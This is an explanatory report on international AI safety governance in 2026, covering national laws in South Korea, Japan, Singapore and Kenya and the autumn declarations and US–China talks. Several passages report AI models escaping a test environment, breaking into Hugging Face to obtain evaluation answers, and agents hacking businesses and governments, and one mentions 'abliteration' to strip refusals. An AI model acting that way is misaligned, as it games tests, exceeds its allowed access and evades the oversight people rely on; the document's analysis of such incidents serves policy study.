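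It is especially hard to say what Japan would have done without the G7 code, because Japanese officials led the work on it. White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* notes that Japan relied on voluntary guidelines before it had an AI law. Japan would probably have passed a light law even without the code. Most of the Japanese company reports would probably not exist without it, because the companies wrote them to answer the Hiroshima questionnaire. There is fairly good evidence that the code led to the reports, but only weak evidence that it influenced the law.

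### South Korea's binding law

Of the four countries, South Korea went furthest in legislating on AI. Its National Assembly approved the AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, following an agreement between the ruling and opposition parties (MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026)). The Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and adds duties for "high-impact" systems in sensitive areas such as healthcare.

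Separate duties apply to "high-performance" AI, defined as systems trained with a total of at least 10²⁶ calculations. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that their operators may have to manage risks throughout a system's life, protect users and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The law also applies to foreign systems that affect Korean users. The threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations would be presumed to need the extra safety measures in France but would fall outside this part of the Korean law.

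Korean officials described South Korea's AI safety rules as the first formal safety requirements for frontier AI in any country, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). The claim is true only if it excludes the EU, whose requirements began in August 2025, and California, whose requirements began three weeks before South Korea's.

The law poses little risk to companies for now. According to the International Trade Administration, an American government agency, the ministry will generally put off investigations and fines for a grace period of at least one year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, reports that the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000) per violation and that the ministry can still order a company to correct a fault. A fine that size would hardly affect a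 frontier developer. A public correction order, or the loss of Korean customers, would probably matter more.

The delay gives companies time to work out what the law means. Ynet's *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026) reports that start-ups complained that its language was vague. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that one system can be both high-impact and high-performance, and so face two sets of duties. A hospital's diagnostic tool built on a very large model might be both. Chambers and Partners' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* reports that the ministry has opened a help desk and announced a task force to consider revisions from February 2026.

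South Korea would probably have passed a general AI law without the Seoul summit. Its legislators had been debating AI bills since before the summit, and Eichen, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, describes the law as following the EU's and Colorado's. The Seoul commitments also contain no computing threshold, whereas President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same figure as the Korean law, 10²⁶. South Korea had just asked companies to promise safety frameworks, which may have made legislators keener to include frontier models, but the evidence for this is weak. Naver's framework cannot be credited to the law, because Naver published it before the law took effect.

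### Kenya's place in the Network

Kenya has no frontier AI developer and little power over most of the companies whose models Kenyans use. The Kenya News Agency reported that when the Network began, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, hoped it would help make AI's benefits available to all nations. In practice, membership has allowed Kenyans to help test models in Kiswahili by marking answers and writing tasks on fraud for Singapore to run.

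Kenya's AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 is much broader, covering research, training and the use of AI in health, farming, schools and public services. *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* (Njaaga, 2026) puts its cost at 152 billion shillings, or about $1.2 billion. This is the amount the plan requires, not the amount the Treasury has set aside. The government does not appear to have published how much of it would go to testing models, or how many people it employs to test them.

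Foreign donors play a large role in Kenyan AI policy. Germany, the EU, Canada and Britain helped develop Kenya's AI strategy, according to The Standard. The International Science Council (2026) finds that most of the country's AI research money comes from foreign grants and multinational companies. It also notes that Kenya has no AI law and relies on its Data Protection Act of 2019 instead.

Other help comes as computing time and training. In February 2026 an Italian-backed programme announced 1.5 million hours on AI processors for 130 innovators across Africa (Italian Embassy in Nairobi, *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact*, 2026). That averages about 11,500 hours each, or one processor running nonstop for almost sixteen months. The hours are for projects on climate, food and voice AI in local languages. But the Ugandan speech study described earlier needed only about 20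 hours, so a small part of one innovator's share could cover a good deal of testing. Kenya's shortage of permanent evaluators may be harder to fix. The Joint SDG Fund describes a four-day course for public servants in Nairobi that May, which could introduce officials to the subject but could hardly train someone to run an evaluation.

Kenyan officials and academics have started to use the international assessments. In September 2026 they met at Daystar University to discuss the findings of the International AI Safety Report (Kimaiyo, 2026, *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*). The meeting is a small sign of interest in severe risks as well as economic growth.

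Without the Network, Kenya would probably still have an AI strategy, because its donors and its own ministries had other reasons to want one, but it would probably not have written fraud tasks for a ten-member test of AI agents. The evidence for this effect is unusually strong because published records show who did what, but the effect is small. Kenya has also reached the third stage in a limited way without passing through the second, since a few of its experts now help test models although no Kenyan rule requires anyone to.

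### Testing before release

The norm of testing powerful models before release has taken a different form in each country. Japan, Singapore and South Korea joined the smaller group at Bletchley that discussed testing new models with government involvement. Kenya signed only the broader declaration, which also supports testing.

| | Adoption in national rules | Evidence of changed practice |
|---|---|---|
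| Singapore | Voluntary test kits and accredited testing firms | Outside firms tested 17 applications in 2025, though not necessarily before release |
| Japan | Guidelines without penalties; a plan for the government institute to evaluate frontier models | Companies describe their tests in Hiroshima reports, which nobody verifies |
| South Korea | Legal duty to manage the risks of the largest models; most fines deferred | Naver published a safety framework, but before the law took effect |
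| Kenya | None | Kenyans wrote and marked tests, but of models already released |

None of the four countries gives its testing institute the power to stop a release. There is also no good evidence that any of them has reached the fourth stage, which is lower risk. Serious incidents involving AI agents became more common in 2026, but more capable agents could explain that even if the guidance helped.

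The strictness of a country's rules is also a poor measure of how much international norms influenced it. South Korea has the strictest rule, but there is only weak evidence that a shared norm produced it. The evidence of influence is clearest in Kenya, which has no rule. Comparing laws alone would therefore overstate the summits' influence on South Korea and understate the Network's influence on Kenya.

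### Pooling resources

All four countries depend on models trained by foreign companies. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, proposes that middle-sized economies build frontier models together, sharing computing power, energy, data and skilled staff. They write from Sweden, which they think could not sustain frontier development alone. Such a country could otherwise adopt foreign models and risk another government cutting off access, as the US government did in June 2026, or limit its use of AI and risk falling behind. The partnership could begin with a few countries and admit more once its institutions worked. Sweden might contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers, while another member supplied more chips.

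They argue that this would improve safety as well as access. A customer can test a finished model, but the developer has already decided what behaviour to reward in training. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to find the answers to their evaluation. Buying access to such a model gives a country no influence over how the developer trains or contains it. Members of a partnership could choose to reward honesty, for example, or to slow down development.

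Until recently, training a frontier model required an enormous number of chips in one place and more electricity than any single European site could supply. Distributed training lets data centres in different countries train the same model, each doing part of the work and exchanging updates with the rest, so a partnership could use the chips its members already have.

A partnership would still have too little computing power. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that Europe has about a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States, and they expect a substantial gap until at least 2030. Nobody has yet demonstrated the newest distributed methods at the scale of the largest models. The partnership might therefore spend heavily on a model well behind the American ones, and its members would still want access to the American models for cyber defence.

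The safety argument is also uncertain. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey accept that a partnership would not favour safety by default. Governments that had paid for a national asset might be as impatient for results as a company's investors. A new frontier developer would also add a competitor to the race, and in the game of testing and skipping, the others have to watch each extra player. Training across several countries would give thieves more sites from which to try to steal the weights.

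Japan's second plan calls for avoiding excessive reliance on any one country or company, and for an international network of trustworthy AI that includes open-weight models. Such a network is a looser aim than building one frontier model together, and would be easier to join.

Sharing the testing would be cheaper still. Singapore already has testing software, Japan plans to hire evaluators, and Kenya can supply tasks in Kiswahili and people to mark the answers. These three countries and South Korea could fund a permanent joint team and give each member direct access to the computers. The team could start with open-weight models, which it could test without anyone's permission.

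Closed models would be harder to test. A developer that sells in both Japan and South Korea has a commercial reason to cooperate with a joint request, but it could still refuse, or its own government could forbid it to share the model. A joint team would also have no say in how developers train their models, and control over training is the main advantage claimed for building a model jointly. Testing still looks like the better first investment for most middle-sized countries, because it would produce useful results within months and a partnership that later built a model would need the same evaluators.

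## September to December 2026: new declarations and the US–China talks

Most promises companies have made since Bletchley concern what they will do before releasing a model, but in 2026 models caused harm before they were released. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during a test. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Scott, 2026) reports that other agents tried to hack businesses and governments, and sometimes succeeded.

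A promise to test a model does not cover this danger, and the testing can even add to it, because a thorough test gives a capable model tools, a goal and a reason to look for shortcuts. Such incidents are also hard for outsiders to investigate. The victim can see a break-in, but usually only the developer has records of what the model was doing and whether anyone had told it to. That autumn, heads of government began asking for ways to check on developers as well as for more promises.

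### The Call for Control

On 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders of Norway and Finland are listed first. The other countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By 22 September, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed (Stanciuc, 2026).

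The leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They also cited warnings from scientists and executives that development could outpace anyone's ability to manage the risks. The leaders put the incidents first in their explanation, which suggests these mattered to them. But several of their governments had supported safety testing since Bletchley, so the incidents probably strengthened an existing view.

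The leaders ask companies for transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, but only a legislature or regulator can make testing mandatory. The EU already requires developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks, while Kenya, which also signed, has no AI law.

The wording on access is more useful because it calls for qualified evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks. Evaluators can therefore judge an offer of access by what it would let them find out. For example, someone who can only type questions into a finished product cannot find out what the model would do without its safeguards. The EU's code provides for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but gives them no such standard for judging it.

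Testing before deployment would not have prevented the July break-in, which happened during a test. The leaders' request that governments coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents is more relevant to that case, because those reports could prompt other developers to strengthen their own test environments. The leaders also want every region to have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation, but they did not say who would pay for it. That access could be the most valuable part of the Call for Kenya, which has marked and written tests for the Network but has no record of running a model in those tests.

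### An institution for thresholds

In their most ambitious proposal, the leaders ask United Nations members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. No earlier text in the series that began at Bletchley had proposed such a body.

The wording leaves open whether an institution that "enables" verification would send its own inspectors to developers or only supply methods for national institutes to use. Sending inspectors would require the consent of the developer's home government. Supplying methods would avoid that requirement but leave each government to vouch for its own companies.

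The leaders named a meeting to be called when a threshold is reached, but not the other steps this would require. States would first have to define the threshold precisely enough to measure. Someone would have to run the test, and the result would have to reach the institution. States would also need some idea of what they might decide when they met.

Suppose an agent crosses the threshold if it breaks into a given practice network without help in at least half of its attempts. An institute runs 20 attempts and the agent succeeds in 11, or 55%. The standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 20), or about 11 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 22 points. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 77%, so nobody could say with confidence that the agent had crossed the threshold. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 380 attempts.

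Another institute might also get a different result by using better prompts or tools. The institution would therefore need a rule for uncertain results. It could convene states when the best estimate reaches 50%, which would cause some false alarms, or wait until the whole uncertainty range is above 50%, which could be too late. The first rule seems better because an unnecessary meeting does much less harm than a missed danger.

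A developer may not want to report a result that would prompt governments to meet about its product. An institution that relied on companies to report would miss some of these results, unless national law required disclosure. The institution could test open-weight models without anyone's permission, but the most capable models are closed and American, and the US government rejects global governance of AI.

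The UN Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September, two days after the Call. The Council can bind all UN members, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions. None of the five was listed as a signatory of the Call. When governments and companies listed the groundwork for their own declaration in Paris in November, they mentioned the Council's meeting but no resolution, so the meeting probably produced no decision.

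### The White House accord

The US government preferred a voluntary scheme with American companies. On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, including systems far less capable than people.

On 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for carrying out the accord, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls, the procedures a company uses to check its own work, are due by 31 January 2027.

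The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are ready. An audit that began immediately might have to judge each company against that company's own rules. An auditor that a company chooses and pays also has some reason to avoid offending it, but could still learn more from internal records than outside researchers can from published documents.

Foreign users have a stake in the accord because they depend on these companies' models. If a bank in Nairobi uses an American model to answer customers, a good audit in California makes the bank safer too. But the accord is between American companies and the US president, and it gives Kenya's government no right to read the audit or help write the standards. After the June suspension, foreign governments also have reason to worry that Washington might respond to a bad audit by cutting off users abroad rather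 than asking the company to fix the problem.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, President Macron hosted a meeting on AI safety at the Élysée Palace. About 50 people took part, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The French presidency published the outcome as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), while the Dutch government called it a declaration.

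Lists of the signatories differ. Press reports on 10 November named six countries and ten companies, including the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The latest official list, in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has the same date but names nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also names nine companies, which are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI is not on the official list. Others can still sign the declaration.

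#### Evaluation and published findings

The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They wanted to build on existing frameworks and mentioned the Network as a way to make results easier to compare across regions. They set no date for the framework and did not say who would write it.

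Their promise to publish is more specific. They agreed to release the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could contain testing tools, risk assessments and results. This would fill a gap in the Hiroshima reports, in which companies described their tests but rarely gave the results. If two developers each reported how many of the same 40 hacking tasks their models completed, along with the time limit and tools they allowed, a small institute could compare the models. It could also repeat the test on either model if its weights were public.

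The word "non-sensitive" is the weak point. Evaluators have good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, but a company could also call a result sensitive because it was embarrassing. The signatories could limit this by publishing the name of the test, the date and a broad grade even when they withhold the rest.

#### Outside testing and shutdown

On paper, the firmest clause is a commitment to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" set or recognised by national authorities, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. The requirements therefore depend on the country. A company may face detailed legal duties in France, only guidelines without penalties in Japan, and no standard at all where the authorities have not set or recognised one.

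The clause on outside testing is much weaker. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluators where appropriate, in proportion to the risk and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that now gives evaluators two weeks with a model could satisfy the clause by continuing to do so. The Call's leaders had asked for enough access to judge the risk, which could require a company to change its practices.

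Developers also promise mechanisms to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. This clause is the most relevant to the July break-in, because a developer that noticed a model leaving its test environment could use such a mechanism to stop it, whether or not it had planned to release the model. The promise applies only to operations within the developer's control, so it doesn't cover copies of an open-weight model running on other people's computers.

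The signatories did not say when a developer must use the mechanism, and did not tie it to a threshold as companies had at Seoul. The Paris clause ensures that a company can stop, but leaves the decision to the company. An outsider could check compliance with part of the clause by asking for a drill in which staff start a harmless model, give the order to halt and time how long the model takes to stop.

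The developers were more cautious about open-weight models. They acknowledged the risk of people removing safeguards, including by "abliteration" (altering a model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests), but wanted to preserve the benefits of open weights for research and safety. They did not promise any particular measure, perhaps because several signatories publish or host open models.

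#### Alerts and whistleblowers

The signatories committed themselves in general terms to sharing information and to early warning systems. But they only "recognize the value" of agreeing how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents and failures of control. They also see value in exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. So they have not agreed what counts as a serious incident, how quickly anyone must report one, or who would receive the report. The EU's code, by contrast, sets a deadline for a developer's first report.

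Governments promised to offer secure, confidential channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. This may be the easiest promise to check, because a year from now anyone could see whether Finland or Canada has such a channel and whether its law protects those who use it. Employees are often the first to know that a company has skipped a test, so these channels could make violations more likely to be discovered, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

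This protection depends on where people work, not on whether their employer signed. Britain signed, so staff at Google DeepMind in London should benefit if the government keeps its promise, even though Google did not sign. An OpenAI employee in San Francisco would have to rely on American law, even though OpenAI signed, because the French government can't stop an American employer from dismissing someone.

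The governments also recognised that laws should establish who is responsible for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders. If an American AI agent damaged a Dutch hospital's records, the hospital would want to know whether to sue the developer or the firm that deployed the agent, and in which country. The declaration does not resolve these questions or commit any government to passing a law that would do so.

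### Who is missing, and whether shared limits should come first

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised the declaration as too weak. Stanciuc, reporting the criticism, cites the absence of shared risk limits. A shared limit would oblige every signatory to stop at the same measured point, for example when a model gives beginners substantial help with a biological weapon. Without one, two companies could get the same result on the same test, and one could release its model while the other held back. Both would have complied with the Paris declaration, but the company that held back would have lost business.

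Macron defended the outcome as a set of commitments on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of risks, better sharing of alerts, and responsibility for developers. One could add that companies can't comply with a common limit until they measure risk in the same way, so they need a common evaluation framework first. That is a good reason for not setting numerical limits in November 2026, but it doesn't explain why the signatories set no date for agreeing on them, or why they didn't agree on a few broad limits that need little measurement, such as a ban on continuing to run a model that has escaped its test environment.

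The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Bessent's participation shows that the US government was willing to discuss the subject, but it has not promised to receive alerts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft or to protect their whistleblowers, although it has more power over these companies than any other government. The table shows how commitments overlap for some of the companies that signed at Seoul.

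| Company | Seoul commitments | Deadlines under the White House accord | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Meta, Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Yes | No | No |

Google and Meta have therefore accepted outside audits at home without signing the Paris text. Mistral AI's signature is weak evidence that it will publish its test results, given its record on the Seoul commitments.

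Governments' support is also spread across different texts. Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both the Call and the Paris Declaration. Britain, France and Japan did not sign the Call but later signed the Paris Declaration, perhaps because they were unwilling to endorse a new international institution, which the Paris text does not mention. All ten of the Network's members except South Korea and the United States have backed at least one of the two texts.

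### The US–China incident channel

China and the United States dealt with AI mainly through meetings between their presidents. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They discussed guardrails for AI in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

On 24 September, as Xi began talks at the White House, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" (Business Standard, *Trump to discuss AI with Xi*, 2026). Two days later, the two governments nevertheless announced a channel for handling AI incidents. They also scheduled a separate dialogue on AI for November and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

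The channel would be most useful when one country might mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at a Chinese company and breaks into an American power company. American investigators trace the traffic to China and suspect the Chinese government. If Beijing has already warned Washington that a company has lost control of an agent, and said which systems it may try to enter, the Americans can block it and have less reason to retaliate. Both governments benefit from such warnings, so neither needs the threat of a penalty to use the channel.

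Governments gain less from reporting every incident. A warning can embarrass the government that sends it or reveal how capable its companies' models are. A state could also describe a deliberate attack as an accident, so the receiving government would have to decide how far to believe the message. Technical records, such as a log of the agent's actions, would make a warning more credible but could also reveal secrets.

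*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expects the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping people in command. He presented the dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If Washington considers any model's escape from a test serious but Beijing reports only incidents that cause physical damage, Washington could wrongly take Beijing's silence to mean that nothing serious has happened.

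A sensible first step would be for the United States and China to agree on a short list of incidents they will always report to each other, such as an AI agent entering the other country's critical infrastructure. They could then send test messages at night to check whether the right official responds. They could do both without agreeing on regulation.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he opposed strong regulations on AI and would not allow them. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) emphasises this rejection and contrasts it with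 Xi's call for human control.

China's account is more limited. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It mentions no agreed guardrails, but it does report that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their wider relationship, so the Chinese side was willing to announce an agreement when it thought there was one.

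One government's description of what both leaders accepted should also be treated with caution, because it is weaker evidence than a joint text. In September, the White House said the leaders had agreed at their summit to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua still wrote "artificial intelligence" in its November account, although the term itself matters little.

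Trump's remarks would be consistent if he supports a few arrangements between governments, such as the incident channel, but opposes rules on American companies. In that case, "minimum guardrails" would help the two countries manage an accident but do little to make developers prevent one.

On 20 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to involve humans in any military decision that AI makes and not to let AI carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen notes that neither side has explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). A commander might study a proposed strike for an hour or approve it in two seconds because the software recommended it. Both involve a human, and another country could not easily tell which had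 happened.

It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. It was still due on 17 November, two days before the leaders met, and neither Xinhua's account of their meeting nor the Reuters report of Bessent's remarks afterwards mentions a session.

The two countries continued to compete over chips during the talks. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking may have lost its force when relations worsened, and the incident channel could be just as vulnerable. But a channel for emergencies is most valuable when relations are bad, so both governments have a reason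 to protect it from other disputes.

### The G20

The G20 summit in Miami is in mid-December, so there was no G20 outcome on AI by early December. Trump and Xi expect to meet again there. They also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) and the Reuters report. That may leave them little time to discuss AI.

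Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to use it to broker a global agreement on AI. Libnanews reports in *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) that the British government said after the Paris meeting that it wanted to take international norms on AI to the G20.

The G20 has an advantage over the groups that signed the Call and the Paris Declaration, because both the United States and China belong to it. Eight of its nineteen member countries have signed at least one of the two texts: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Africa and Türkiye. The European Commission signed the Call. G20 leaders normally publish only what all of them accept, so Britain would still have to persuade the United States, China, India, Brazil and others.

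The G20 set an encouraging precedent in 2015, when it adopted the American and Chinese promise on commercial hacking two months after the two presidents made it. Britain might follow it with an incident channel, starting with the definitions that the United States and China use and opening the system to other members. A requirement to give outside evaluators access to frontier models would be much harder to agree on, because it would apply mainly to companies in the two countries that have signed neither text.

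### The autumn texts compared

| | Access for outside evaluators | Incident reporting | Verification | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | Companies asked to give enough access to assess risks | Governments asked to share reports of serious incidents | Possible international institution to enable it | None |
| White House accord, 29 September | Outside auditors due by 31 December | Not among the deadlines announced in December | Audits; minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 | None; the accord is voluntary |
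| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Developers support independent testing where "appropriate" | General commitment to share information; no agreed definitions or time limits | Oversight by national authorities, published findings and whistleblower channels | None of its own; national laws may apply |
| US–China steps, September to November | None; exchange of testing practice expected | Direct channel agreed; no public threshold for an alert | None announced | None |
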